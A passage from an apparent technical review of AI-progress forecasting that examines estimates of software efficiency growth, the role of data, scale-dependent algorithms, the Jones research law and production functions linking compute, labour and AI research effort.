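MIRI's method also relies on very few models at each capability level. If the first model to reach a level used an unusually large amount of compute, later models make the decline look steep. In a LessWrong forum discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the author acknowledges that xAI's Grok 3 is such an outlier and therefore prefers the median. The author adds that steep declines also appear at levels that don't involve Grok 3, and that leaving out closed models with unknown compute probably makes the estimate too low. Epoch AI has seen the same approach produce rates as absurd as 30,000x a year, so the median of 16x deserves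 more weight than the average of 60x.

Benchmark-based estimates may also be too high if developers train their models for the tests. Epoch AI thinks this is a modest problem, because models that improve on benchmarks also tend to improve at other tasks.

### How much of the progress comes from data

Software efficiency growth of 10x a year is hard to explain by better algorithms alone. The language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so this rate implies that the newer model's software was about a million times more efficient, yet their designs don't look that different. Epoch AI argues that much of the progress came from better data, and credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the best case for this view. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but now they filter their text heavily, generate some of it with other models, and spend billions of dollars on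 material for post-training.

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) tries to separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms using the NanoGPT speedrun. In this public contest, competitors train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. The data and model size stay the same, so the improvement comes only from better training methods and more efficient code. Gundlach estimates that the FLOP required to reach that loss fell about thirtyfold between 2019 and 2026, or 1.6x a year.

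He estimates the contribution of data from how much text it takes to train a model that matches the smallest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. OpenAI probably trained the original on about 100 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). A later replication matched it with fewer than 10 billion, using a carefully filtered collection of web pages. This tenfold reduction brings the total progress to 300-fold, or about 2.2x a year. By this estimate, data accounts for about two-fifths of the progress on a logarithmic scale.

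Most of that saving may have come from changes other than better text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, while the replication used each page once and chose an amount of text better suited to the model's size. Gundlach suspects that better text alone saved only a factor of 2 to 4. The figures are also rough, because OpenAI never published how long it trained GPT-2, and the filtered pages may resemble HellaSwag's questions.

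Cunningham and colleagues report a larger gain for the same milestone. They estimate that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year. This is still well below the 10x estimate, so post-training would have to account for most of the difference.

The source of progress affects how long it can last. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that filtering text for pretraining gave a one-time boost, while developers can keep buying or generating new material for post-training. A forecasting model that attributes all growth in S to better algorithms leaves out this distinction. It also counts gains that may have come from larger data budgets as the work of researchers.

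### Do compute and software simply multiply?

The formula E = C × S assumes that an improvement saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. A method that halves the compute needed for a run of 10^20 FLOP should also halve it for a run of 10^26. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by measuring the gain from each method as a function of compute, f(C). A model trained with the new method on C/f(C) FLOP performs as well as one trained with the old method on C. A single number can describe the improvement if f(C) is constant, but if f(C) rises with C, the method helps large developers more than small ones.

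The researchers began with ablations, experiments that remove one component of a system to see how much it contributed, on a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Most components saved less than a factor of two in compute. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the gain from switching to transformers from LSTMs (the previous standard design), predicts a total of 21.7x, but the researchers measured a combined gain of only 7.9x. This suggests that the improvements partly overlap even at a fixed scale.

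Some advances were too hard to test this way, so their estimates come from the literature: about 2x for models that activate only part of their network at a time (mixture-of-experts models), 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 3x for data. Combined with the tested advances, these give a total gain of about 76x. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a gain of 22,000x between 2012 and 2023, about 290 times as much.

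Scaling experiments explain much of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each design. Loss above the floor fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for transformers and C^−0.067 for LSTMs, where C is compute. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The transformer's advantage roughly doubles, or slightly more than doubles, with each tenfold increase in compute.

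Most other improvements did not show this pattern. A transformer without the main refinements since 2017 improved with scale almost as fast as a modern one, so those refinements save about the same fraction of compute at every size.

The researchers identified one other advance whose value depends on scale, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended spending most additional compute on larger models and relatively little on more text. In 2022, DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study showed that developers should increase both in equal proportion. The earlier rule wasted little compute in small training runs, but the waste grows as runs get larger.

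Extrapolated to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3×10^22 FLOP, the gains since 2012 are:

| Advance | Gain | Depends on scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352x | Yes |
| Chinchilla rule for model size and data | 3.7x | Yes |
| All other improvements they counted | 2.6x | No |
| Total | About 3,360x | |

The two scale-dependent advances account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total is equivalent to 2.1x a year, compared with 2.8x a year for the 22,000-fold gain. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, progress over a decade might have been just 20x, less than the improvement in hardware.

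The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The LSTM experiments stayed below 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure extrapolates the trend across more than five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals ranging from 485x to 35,860x, or 1.8x to 2.6x a year. Varying the exponents another way gives a range of 17x to more than two million. Researchers have also spent far less effort learning to scale LSTMs than transformers, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

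When Ho and colleagues let the scaling exponents differ between designs or change over time, their equations predicted the historical data almost as well as their chosen version did, so their data can't rule out scale-dependence. In the NanoGPT speedrun, improvements helped models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters by similar amounts. The contest began long after the switch to transformers, so this result fits the finding that ordinary refinements don't depend on scale.

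The speedrun also suggests that the experiments missed some of the progress at small scale. Gundlach finds that the experiments account for a gain of only 2.85x at that scale between 2019 and 2023, while the speedrun's average rate implies 6.8x for the same years.

Scale-dependence can't explain the fastest estimates either. MIRI finds the fastest progress by tracking models that reach a fixed level of performance with less and less compute, where scale-dependent advances should help least. Distillation and better data are more likely explanations. Epoch AI makes a similar point about the year before its February 2026 analysis, when models improved a lot although training compute grew little.

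### The choice of reference model

If f(C) rises with compute, growth in S depends on which old model the researcher uses as a baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but otherwise using the same methods. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year. Their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at 2x, so measured progress against that baseline is zero. The LSTM comparison shows growth only because the existing advantage of transformers over LSTMs increases with compute.

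Forecasts that combine numbers from different studies can count the same algorithmic progress twice. Cotra's compute requirement, for example, assumes 2020 algorithms, so S in her model should measure only progress made after 2020. But the 3x rate comes from data that begin in 2012, and some of it reflects the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which developers were already using by 2020. Applying that rate to a 2020 baseline therefore counts some progress that the baseline already includes. Later gains from post-training may offset the error, but only by coincidence.

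### What happens if compute stops growing

As long as compute keeps growing, the distinction has little effect on a forecast, because developers can keep using methods that work best at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues compare two simple rules to show what happens when growth stops. The usual rule is:

capability = S × C

Their extreme alternative is:

capability = min(S, C) × C

S is the quality of the algorithms researchers have discovered. Under the second rule, better algorithms help only while S is below C, because beyond that point developers lack the compute to take advantage of them.

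Suppose both quantities start at 1, S grows 3x a year, and C grows 4x a year for three years and then stops.

| Year | C | S | S × C | min(S, C) × C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
| 3 | 64 | 27 | 1,728 | 1,728 |
| 4 | 64 | 81 | 5,184 | 4,096 |
| 5 | 64 | 243 | 15,552 | 4,096 |
| 6 | 64 | 729 | 46,656 | 4,096 |

The two rules give identical results for the first three years, so a forecaster with data only from those years couldn't tell which was correct. In year 4, capability under the second rule reaches a ceiling of 64 × 64 and stays there, although researchers keep finding better algorithms. Anyone who measured software progress as a residual would conclude that it had stopped.

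If developers then obtained ten times as much compute, capability would rise tenfold under the first rule but a hundredfold under the second, because the extra compute would let them use the algorithms discovered in the meantime. A pause in compute growth could therefore end in a sudden jump in capability.

The real relationship probably lies between the two rules. No one knows how close today's algorithms are to exhausting today's compute, so the ceiling could be near or far. Slower compute growth would matter even if compute never stopped growing. In the LSTM comparison, the advantage of transformers grows 63% a year when compute grows 4.1x a year. If compute grew only 2x a year, the same relationship would give about 27%. A lack of compute here reduces the value of discoveries that researchers have already made. This is separate from the effect in Whitfill and colleagues' model, where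 less compute means fewer experiments and therefore fewer discoveries.

Cunningham and colleagues also reply to this argument. Researchers may have found methods that favour large scale because compute was growing. They had little reason to look for algorithms that suit small training runs, since larger budgets would soon make those algorithms obsolete. They also couldn't easily have discovered methods that need far more compute than anyone had, because they couldn't have tested them. If compute stopped growing for a long time, researchers, or AI systems doing research, might learn to get more from the same hardware. Academic laboratories with small budgets already do this to some extent.

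The NanoGPT speedrun provides some support for this reply. Its competitors work at a fixed small scale, and their improvements help small models slightly more than large ones. The contest's founder, Keller Jordan, expects that some of the improvements won't work at larger scales. Progress in the contest has also sped up recently. Evidently, people can improve small training runs when they have a reason to, though part of the gain comes from tuning to this contest.

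The speedrun's long-run rate is still modest. If compute stopped growing and S grew only 1.6x a year, effective compute would take almost 20 years to grow 10,000-fold. At the usual 3x a year, it would take a little over eight. Both figures leave out any speed-up from automated research. The slower one also leaves out better data and post-training, which could both continue after compute stops growing.

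## From research effort to research stock to software efficiency

Estimates of past growth in S come from a period when laboratories did more research every year. To predict how S would grow if research expanded faster, more slowly or not at all, a modeller needs an equation that links research effort to software progress. Most models that include such an equation take it from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to explain productivity growth in a whole economy.

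### The Jones law

Jones's equation is a law of motion, a rule for how a quantity changes from one moment to the next. For AI software, it is:

dS/dt = δ R^λ S^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which software efficiency rises. R is research effort, λ is the duplication exponent, β is the difficulty exponent, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate:

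growth rate of S = δ R^λ ÷ S^β

More effort raises the growth rate, while a higher level of S lowers it as long as β is positive.

The exponent λ reflects duplicated work. When more people do research at the same time, some of them test the same ideas, which economists call "stepping on toes". If λ is 1, nobody duplicates anything and doubling the effort doubles the pace of research, but if λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the pace by only 41%. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of studies from many fields that found the stepping-on-toes effect to be fairly strong.

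The exponent β reflects how quickly researchers use up the easy improvements. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data, as the Chinchilla study did. Researchers can make each of these gains only once. A fourfold rise in S halves the growth rate that a given amount of effort produces if β is 0.5, and cuts it to a quarter if β is 1.

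Earlier discoveries can also make later ones easier, for example by providing better tools. β is the net result of this help and the growing difficulty of making discoveries, and it would be negative if the help were the larger effect. If β were zero, constant effort would keep S growing at a constant rate forever. Evidence from older industries suggests that β is positive. Cunningham and colleagues report that firms in fields from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research to keep productivity growing steadily.

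The constant δ has no meaning of its own because its value depends on the units of R. Modellers choose it to make the model reproduce a known growth rate. *GATE* measures R in dollars and starts from software growth of 70% a year on research spending of $5 billion a year. With β = 0.32 and λ = 0.14, this gives δ ≈ 0.031. However, the calculation of β uses λ = 0.4, which would make δ about 0.00009. Rebuilding the model from these figures therefore requires picking one value of λ and recalculating.

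### Adding up the research

The law describes a flow of improvements. To find the stock of research behind them, multiply both sides by βS^(β−1):

βS^(β−1) × dS/dt = βδR^λ

By the chain rule of calculus, the left side is the rate of change of S^β. The right side no longer contains S, so both sides can be added up from the starting date to a later date t:

S^β = S₀^β + βδQ, where Q = ∫ R^λ dt

S₀ is software efficiency at the starting date, and Q is the research stock accumulated since then. A given addition to Q raises S^β by the same amount whether researchers do the work early or late. If effort rises enough to double R^λ, the same sequence of improvements therefore arrives in half the time.

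Q depends on how researchers' work is spread over time, as well as on the total number of years they have worked. Suppose λ is 0.5. A hundred researchers working for one year add 10 units to Q (the square root of 100). Ten researchers working for ten years put in the same hundred researcher-years but add about 32 units (ten times the square root of 10), because they duplicate less of each other's work.

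Once Q is far above its starting value, S is roughly proportional to Q^(1/β). Doubling the stock then doubles S if β is 1 and quadruples it if β is 0.5.

The term S₀^β represents what researchers achieved before the starting date. A modeller could convert it into an equivalent amount of earlier research and use that as Q's starting value. Erdil and colleagues advise caution about extending the law indefinitely into the past, because there are few fields where we have reason to think the same exponents have always applied.

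### Which models keep a separate stock

In the stock form, each value of Q corresponds to exactly one value of S, so most models can leave Q out. METR writes the law as dS/dt = R × S^(1−β), with δ dropped and the effect of λ built into the formula for R. Tadepalli, GATE, and Whitfill and colleagues also write the law in terms of research effort and the current level of software, so the research stock is implicit in S.

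The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has the same structure. Research effort and the current level of S determine how fast S rises, with no separate equation for Q. In Davidson's model, one production function calculates the input to software research, and another step converts that input into efficiency gains, according to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*.

Erdil and colleagues use the integrated form because it suits estimation. Between any two dates, S^β changes by βδ times the research added in that period. If researchers know S at both dates and the effort between them, this gives one equation for the unknowns λ, β and δ.

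A model needs a separate Q if the same research stock can correspond to different levels of S. This happens if discoveries take a year to reach finished models, or if developers can also raise S by buying better data.

### Growth in the long run

Suppose research effort grows at a constant rate. S can also grow at a constant rate only if R^λ and S^β grow equally fast, since the growth rate of S is δ times their ratio. R^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of R, and S^β at β times the growth rate of S. Setting these equal gives:

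growth rate of S = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research. If effort triples every year, S also triples when r is 1, but grows only 1.7x a year when r is 0.5.

Long-run growth in S depends on how fast research effort grows, not on its level. A laboratory that doubles its effort once and then continues to expand at its old rate gets a temporary burst of progress. S ends up 2^r times as high as it would have been, but its growth rate returns to the old value. Economists call such models semi-endogenous. They determine the growth rate within the model, but progress would slow without growth in the inputs. Automated research can change this because AI then supplies part of R.

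The value of β also depends on how the modeller measures software. Suppose one researcher uses S and another uses its square. The second measure grows twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, so β is half as large and r is twice as large, even though the research is the same. Values of β from two papers are comparable only if both define efficiency in the same way. Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing a measure that should eventually grow exponentially when effort does.

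### How quickly growth settles down

If the growth of R changes, the growth of S takes time to adjust. It moves towards its new long-run rate, and the gap roughly halves each time R^λ doubles. The half-life is therefore:

half-life = ln 2 ÷ (λ × growth rate of R)

β affects the long-run rate itself but drops out of the half-life.

| Yearly growth in R | Half-life if λ = 1 | Half-life if λ = 0.5 |
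|---|---|---|
| 4x | 6 months | 12 months |
| 3x | 7.6 months | 15 months |
| 2x | 12 months | 24 months |
| 1.4x | 25 months | 49 months |

Rapid growth shortens the half-life because recent work soon outweighs older work. If R^λ triples every year, two-thirds of the research stock comes from the past 12 months, so earlier work has relatively little influence.

Whitfill and colleagues rely on this quick adjustment when they assume that S always grows at its long-run rate. They acknowledge that the adjustment would take slightly longer when compute growth slows, but expect it to remain fairly short.

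That is reasonable for the past but questionable for the slowdown they study. In the earlier reconstruction of OpenAI's spending projections, compute growth falls from about 3.3x a year to about 1.4x after 2028. At 1.4x, the half-life is at least two years. With λ = β = 1, S would grow about 17-fold in the five years after the slowdown began, compared with 5.4-fold if its growth switched to the new long-run rate immediately. Effective compute would then reach its projected 2033 level about a year and a half earlier, or about two years earlier with λ = β = 0.5.

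Compute growth might slow more gradually than that. Even so, the missing transition could account for more than a third of the four-year delay that Whitfill and colleagues find for one-month tasks.

### What happens if effort stops growing

The extreme case is a freeze, in which laboratories do the same amount of research each year instead of increasing it. Suppose λ and β are both 1, and research effort has tripled every year for long enough that S is tripling every year too. S is set to 1 when the freeze begins.

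The growth rate of S at that moment is ln 3, or about 1.099 a year. Since the growth rate equals δR/S and S is 1, δR is also 1.099. With β at 1, the law reduces to dS/dt = δR, and R no longer changes, so S rises by 1.099 every year, to 2.10 after one year, 3.20 after two and 4.30 after three.

| Year after the freeze | Growth in S if effort keeps tripling | Growth in S after a freeze, λ = β = 1 | Growth in S after a freeze, λ = β = 0.5 |
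|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3x | 2.10x | 2.40x |
| 2 | 3x | 1.52x | 1.83x |
| 3 | 3x | 1.34x | 1.59x |
| Total | 27x | 4.3x | 7.0x |

Research effort stays at its previous level, so with λ = β = 1 researchers add the same amount to S each year, which is a shrinking fraction of the existing stock. After ten years S has grown 12-fold, whereas continued annual tripling would have multiplied it by 59,000.

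The last column has the same value of r, so S grew at the same rate before the freeze, but progress fades more slowly afterwards. Forecasters can estimate r from a period of steady growth, but not λ and β separately. Two forecasters could therefore fit past data equally well and still disagree about how quickly progress would slow after a freeze.

The freeze also changes the earlier example in which compute stops growing after three years. That example treated software progress as independent of compute, so S continued to triple and reached 729 by year 6. If experiment compute were the only research input and β were 1, S would reach only 116. This loss would be in addition to any loss from algorithms that need larger training runs to be useful.

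### Constant exponents

λ and β are constants in the law, but AI research may change as it advances. Developers might exhaust one family of methods and find the next improvements much harder, or they might find a new family with easy gains. If λ stayed at 0.5 while β rose from 0.5 to 1, the same tripling of effort would in the long run produce growth of 1.7x a year instead of 3x.

Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another, and let them vary over time instead of assuming constant exponents. They expect the effect of AI on research to weaken if people, experiment compute or data become bottlenecks. Their condition for accelerating progress therefore applies at a given moment, and progress that meets it today could slow down later. Letting elasticities vary is more realistic, but the framework can't produce a path for S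 until someone specifies how they will change.

Constant exponents require less data to estimate than exponents that vary over time, but even three fixed parameters are hard to estimate. Erdil and colleagues show that determining λ, β and δ requires at least four measurements of S, and more if the measurements contain random error.

METR accounts for some of the uncertainty about β by drawing a different value for each simulation, from a range of 0.3 to 1. A high β and a slow takeover of research tasks by AI delay the forecast most, but fixing β at 0.9 only moves the median date for 99% automation from 2032 to 2034. Each simulation holds β constant, so the results don't cover the possibility that β rises during the forecast.

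Real progress is also less smooth than the law implies. The efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, improved gradually for years, then jumped in 2020 when its developers introduced neural networks. Erdil and colleagues therefore developed versions of the law with random variation and sudden jumps. They found that the estimates of λ, β and r differ substantially between these versions.

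A more basic problem is that data often fail to show any effect of research effort. Erdil and colleagues report that adding a measure of effort often doesn't significantly improve the law's fit compared with setting λ to zero, which would mean that S advances at the same pace however much research people do. That is hard to believe, so it is more likely that the available data are too poor to test the law. Forecasters use the law mainly because its assumptions are plausible, and it has limited statistical support.

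### No ceiling and no forgetting

Under the Jones law, S can rise without limit, and even after a freeze it eventually passes any level. In reality, training a model to a given standard must take some minimum amount of computation, however good the algorithms are.

Models of what happens after AI takes over research usually include a limit on progress. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden assume that returns to research worsen as software approaches its "effective limits", so progress slows before software reaches them. In the AI Futures Project's model, progress also levels off as AI approaches the limits of intelligence.

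METR's model sets no upper limit on software efficiency (S), and in most of its simulations S grows by a factor of between 1,000 and 10 million by 2035. A limit would change the median date of 99% automation only if it took effect before 2032. It could have a much larger effect on how capable AI becomes afterwards, which Kwa doesn't claim to forecast.

The law also has no term for lost knowledge, and research effort can't be negative, so S can never fall. Erdil and colleagues note that measured productivity in whole economies sometimes falls. An AI laboratory could lose knowledge when experienced staff leave, or when a new type of model makes old techniques useless.

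Forgetting has little effect while research effort grows quickly, but it matters much more after effort freezes. Suppose the research stock S decays at 10% a year in the example with λ = β = 1. As long as effort triples annually, S also triples, and its level is only about 8% lower than without forgetting, because most of the stock is new. In the ten years after a freeze, S grows 8-fold, compared with 12-fold without forgetting. With forgetting, S also never exceeds 12 times its level at the freeze, because researchers eventually spend all their effort replacing what they lose. Models that omit forgetting are therefore most likely to overestimate progress during a long period of flat research budgets.

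### One number for all research

The law reduces complicated activities to two numbers, S and R. S combines improvements that may save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, or help with some tasks and not others. R combines the work of everyone whose research contributes to those improvements, and deciding whom to include is difficult.

Economists have had this problem in other fields. According to Erdil and colleagues, Nicholas Bloom's team wanted to study the falling price of artificial light. They gave up because they couldn't construct a single measure of all the research that lowered it, which spanned electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

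A narrow measure of AI research effort might count only people who develop language models, while a broad one might count all machine-learning researchers. Narrow measures often grow faster, because a new field starts with few people. Suppose S and the narrow group both triple each year while the broad group grows 20%. The narrow measure then gives an r of 1, and the broad measure an r of 6. A forecaster who takes r from a study must project the same measure of effort the study used.

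Tadepalli objects to the single number for a different reason. If research effort is just a total, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, which he finds implausible for AI research. He points out that under the standard law, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. By the same reasoning, enough copies of a weak AI system could match a much more capable one.

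A single total is less of a problem while the mix of researchers stays roughly the same, because headcount then grows about as fast as useful work. AI changes the mix, because a company can run thousands of copies of a system that does some research tasks well and others not at all. Tadepalli therefore divides research into tasks and tracks separately which tasks AI can do and how much work it does per unit of compute. He still enters the result into the Jones law as a single R. Answering the objection thus requires a better account of how people, experiments and AI labour combine to produce research effort, but no change to the law itself.

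## What research effort is made of: people, experiments and AI labour

In the Jones law, research effort (R) is a single number, but laboratories produce it from several inputs. People and AI systems propose changes to a model, write code, interpret results and use experiment compute to test whether the changes work. Forecasters calculate R from these inputs with a formula called a production function. Their choice of function determines how much faster software improves in the forecast when a laboratory gains only labour or only chips.

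### How chips become research

Chips add to research effort by running experiments and by running AI systems that do research.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give a simple formula for total labour once AI can fully replace a researcher:

labour = people + (S × inference compute ÷ c)

Here c is the compute needed to run one AI researcher with base-year software. A laboratory with 1,000 people and enough chips to run 4,000 AI researchers has 5,000 units of labour. If S doubles, the same chips run 8,000 AI researchers, and labour rises to 9,000.

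Today's systems can do only some research tasks, so this formula overstates their contribution. Tadepalli treats tasks as complements, so extra AI labour on one task only partly makes up for a shortage of people on another. He leaves out experiment compute, so his model can't show whether a lack of experiments would hold back automated research. In a July note on how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) divides research output into code and everything else. If researchers spend half their time coding, and AI lets them write ten times as much code but helps with nothing else, the simplest version of METR's formula gives a 3.2-fold rise in output.

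Forecasting models usually tie experiment compute to total compute. The AI Futures Project assumes that developers divide their chips between training, experiments and AI coding in fixed proportions, so doubling C also doubles experiment compute. METR's timelines model uses C directly in its formula for research effort. In both models, the production function determines how much the extra compute adds to R.

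### Three production functions

Write K for experiment compute and L for labour. The simplest production function uses compute alone:

R = K

Whitfill and colleagues use this form, in which extra labour adds nothing, to forecast time horizons. The form can still fit past data well, because if staff and compute have grown together, a modeller can't tell which of them drove progress.

The Cobb-Douglas function, a standard tool in economics, multiplies the inputs:

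R = K^γ × L^(1−γ)

The exponent γ lies between 0 and 1. A 1% increase in compute raises R by γ%, and a 1% increase in labour raises it by (1−γ)%. These percentages don't depend on how much of either input there is, so enough of one can always make up for a shortage of the other.

The constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES, allows for bottlenecks:

R = (γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

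The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is 2 and wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising laboratory will use 2% more compute per worker. When σ is 1, ρ is 0 and the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the inputs are complements. As labour grows, the term L^ρ then shrinks towards zero and R approaches a ceiling of γ^(1/ρ) × K, which only more compute can raise.

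Suppose compute (K) and labour (L) both start at 1, γ is 0.5, and labour rises 100-fold while compute stays fixed. With a Cobb-Douglas function, research effort rises from 1 to √100, or 10. With a CES function where σ = 0.5, and therefore ρ = −1, it rises to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 1.98.

| Production function | R after labour rises 100-fold | R with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 1x | 1x |
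| CES, σ = 0.5 | 1.98x | 2x |
| CES, σ = 0.87 (ρ = −0.155) | 6.7x | 88x |
| Cobb-Douglas | 10x | No limit |
| CES, σ = 2.58 | 35x | No limit |

The weight γ also has a large effect. With γ at 0.8 instead of 0.5, Cobb-Douglas gives only 2.5x.

### The functions that forecasters use

The AI Futures Project uses a CES function to calculate "experiment throughput", the amount of experimental work a laboratory gets done:

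throughput = (γ(K^0.65)^ρ + (1−γ)(L^0.5)^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ ≈ −0.155

L includes only coding labour. Research effort is throughput multiplied by research taste, meaning skill in choosing experiments. The exponents 0.65 and 0.5 replace λ and discount duplicated work separately for each input.

The median value of ρ is close to zero, which makes the function nearly Cobb-Douglas. The forecasters' 90% interval for the speedup in progress from unlimited coding labour runs from 2x to 201x. If ρ is held at −0.155, a 2x speedup corresponds to γ of 0.90 and a 201x speedup to γ of 0.44. A 100-fold increase in coding labour would then multiply throughput by only 1.2 to 3.3.

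With a ceiling of 20x, near the middle of that interval on a logarithmic scale, the increase is 2.1x. Switching to Cobb-Douglas with the same weights would raise it only to 2.4x, while removing the penalty for parallel labour would raise it to 3.9x. Over this range, the assumption about duplicated work affects the increase more than the assumption about substitution does.

These parameters are judgements rather than measurements, and come from answers to hypothetical questions, such as how much progress would slow if a laboratory had a tenth of its experiment compute. The forecasters also cite a survey with 12 responses, but they use it to support how they model research taste.

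METR uses a Cobb-Douglas function:

R = (effective labour)^α × C^ζ

Effective labour is human labour after people have moved to the tasks AI can't do. Thomas Kwa samples α + ζ from a range of 0.8 to 1, and the share of that total that goes to α, labour's exponent, from 0.12 to 0.35. He calls his values educated guesses, based on other timelines models and asking around. At the middle of both ranges, α is about 0.21 and ζ about 0.69, so 100 times as much labour gives 2.6 times as much research effort. Across the full ranges, the increase is 1.6 to 5.0 times, which overlaps heavily with the AI Futures result.

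Kwa assumes that human labour doubles every year until 2029 while compute grows 2.6x a year. With the same exponents, research effort grows about 2.2x a year before any gain from automation, and compute accounts for four-fifths of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If compute stopped growing, research effort would grow only 1.16x a year.

Eli Lifland, one of the AI Futures forecasters, rejected Cobb-Douglas because it implies that infinite compute would produce infinitely fast progress even with a fixed number of people. Kwa doesn't find this so implausible. He guesses that researchers with infinite compute could reach superintelligence in days to weeks, then find algorithms that would otherwise take billions of years to discover. More practically, he replies that the ratio of effective labour to compute changes by only 10x to 100x during the forecast, too little for the two functions to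 differ much. This holds best for simulations that reach 99% automation around 2034, in which the ratio hardly changes. Kwa acknowledges that Cobb-Douglas makes his forecast earlier, and that the ratio matters most in the fastest simulations.

### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu were the first to try to estimate σ for AI research. They collected data through 2024, starting in 2016 for OpenAI, 2014 for DeepMind, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek. Their main regressions use 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

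They infer σ from how laboratories responded to prices. If a laboratory minimises the cost of its research, its ratio of compute to labour should follow this equation:

ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

Computation became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade. The more easily compute replaces labour, the more a laboratory should have increased its compute per employee, so the slope of the fitted line gives σ.

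Each variable required some guesswork. Headcounts come from the business database PitchBook and include staff who do no research. Wages come from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI where available, and otherwise from job postings and salary websites. The price of compute is the rental price of the chips each company probably used. For research compute, Whitfill and Wu had only a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training compute in 2024, so they applied that ratio to every company in every year.

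The baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes. But this specification doesn't account for how large the best models have become. An experiment that was informative in 2016 may reveal little about a model trained with thousands of times as much compute.

Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second specification, which replaces K with the number of experiments a laboratory could run near the scale of its largest models:

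frontier experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

The factor x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If a run with a thousandth of the compute is informative enough, x is 1,000. This change adds training compute to the regression as a control variable, and the estimate of σ drops to −0.10. Theory rules out a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would make frontier experiments and labour perfect complements, so extra researchers would be useless without more experiments.

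Both answers come from the same history. As computation got cheaper, laboratories bought so much more of it that labour's share of costs fell, as it would if compute could replace labour. But frontier models grew faster than computation got cheaper, so the cost of one full-scale experiment rose faster than wages. Measured by that cost, the falling labour share suggests that laboratories kept paying for increasingly expensive experiments because labour couldn't replace them.

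Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with different samples and methods. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| Sample or method | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
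| Local wages used to isolate price changes | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar in every case, which is fair for frontier experiments but overstates the similarity for raw compute. With the different compute prices, σ for raw compute falls below 1, the dividing line between substitutes and complements, and the estimate for 2020 onwards is too uncertain to show whether σ is above or below 1.

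The frontier result has a more serious problem. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier experiments changes only if x does. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. A fixed ratio also puts the same training-compute figures on both sides of the regression, which helps explain why the regression accounts for 98% of the variation in the data.

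The one-third ratio is doubtful even for OpenAI. Epoch AI traces it to reports of $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but the $1 billion was an accounting charge for costs spread over several years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI actually spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024, and notes that nobody outside the company knows how it separates the two categories. An error in the ratio would affect σ only if the ratio was wrong by a different factor in different years. Evidence from the year after the data end suggests that the true ratio can change. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

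The baseline uses better data, but adding training compute to the regression completely changed the estimate of σ, which shouldn't have happened if the baseline were correctly specified.

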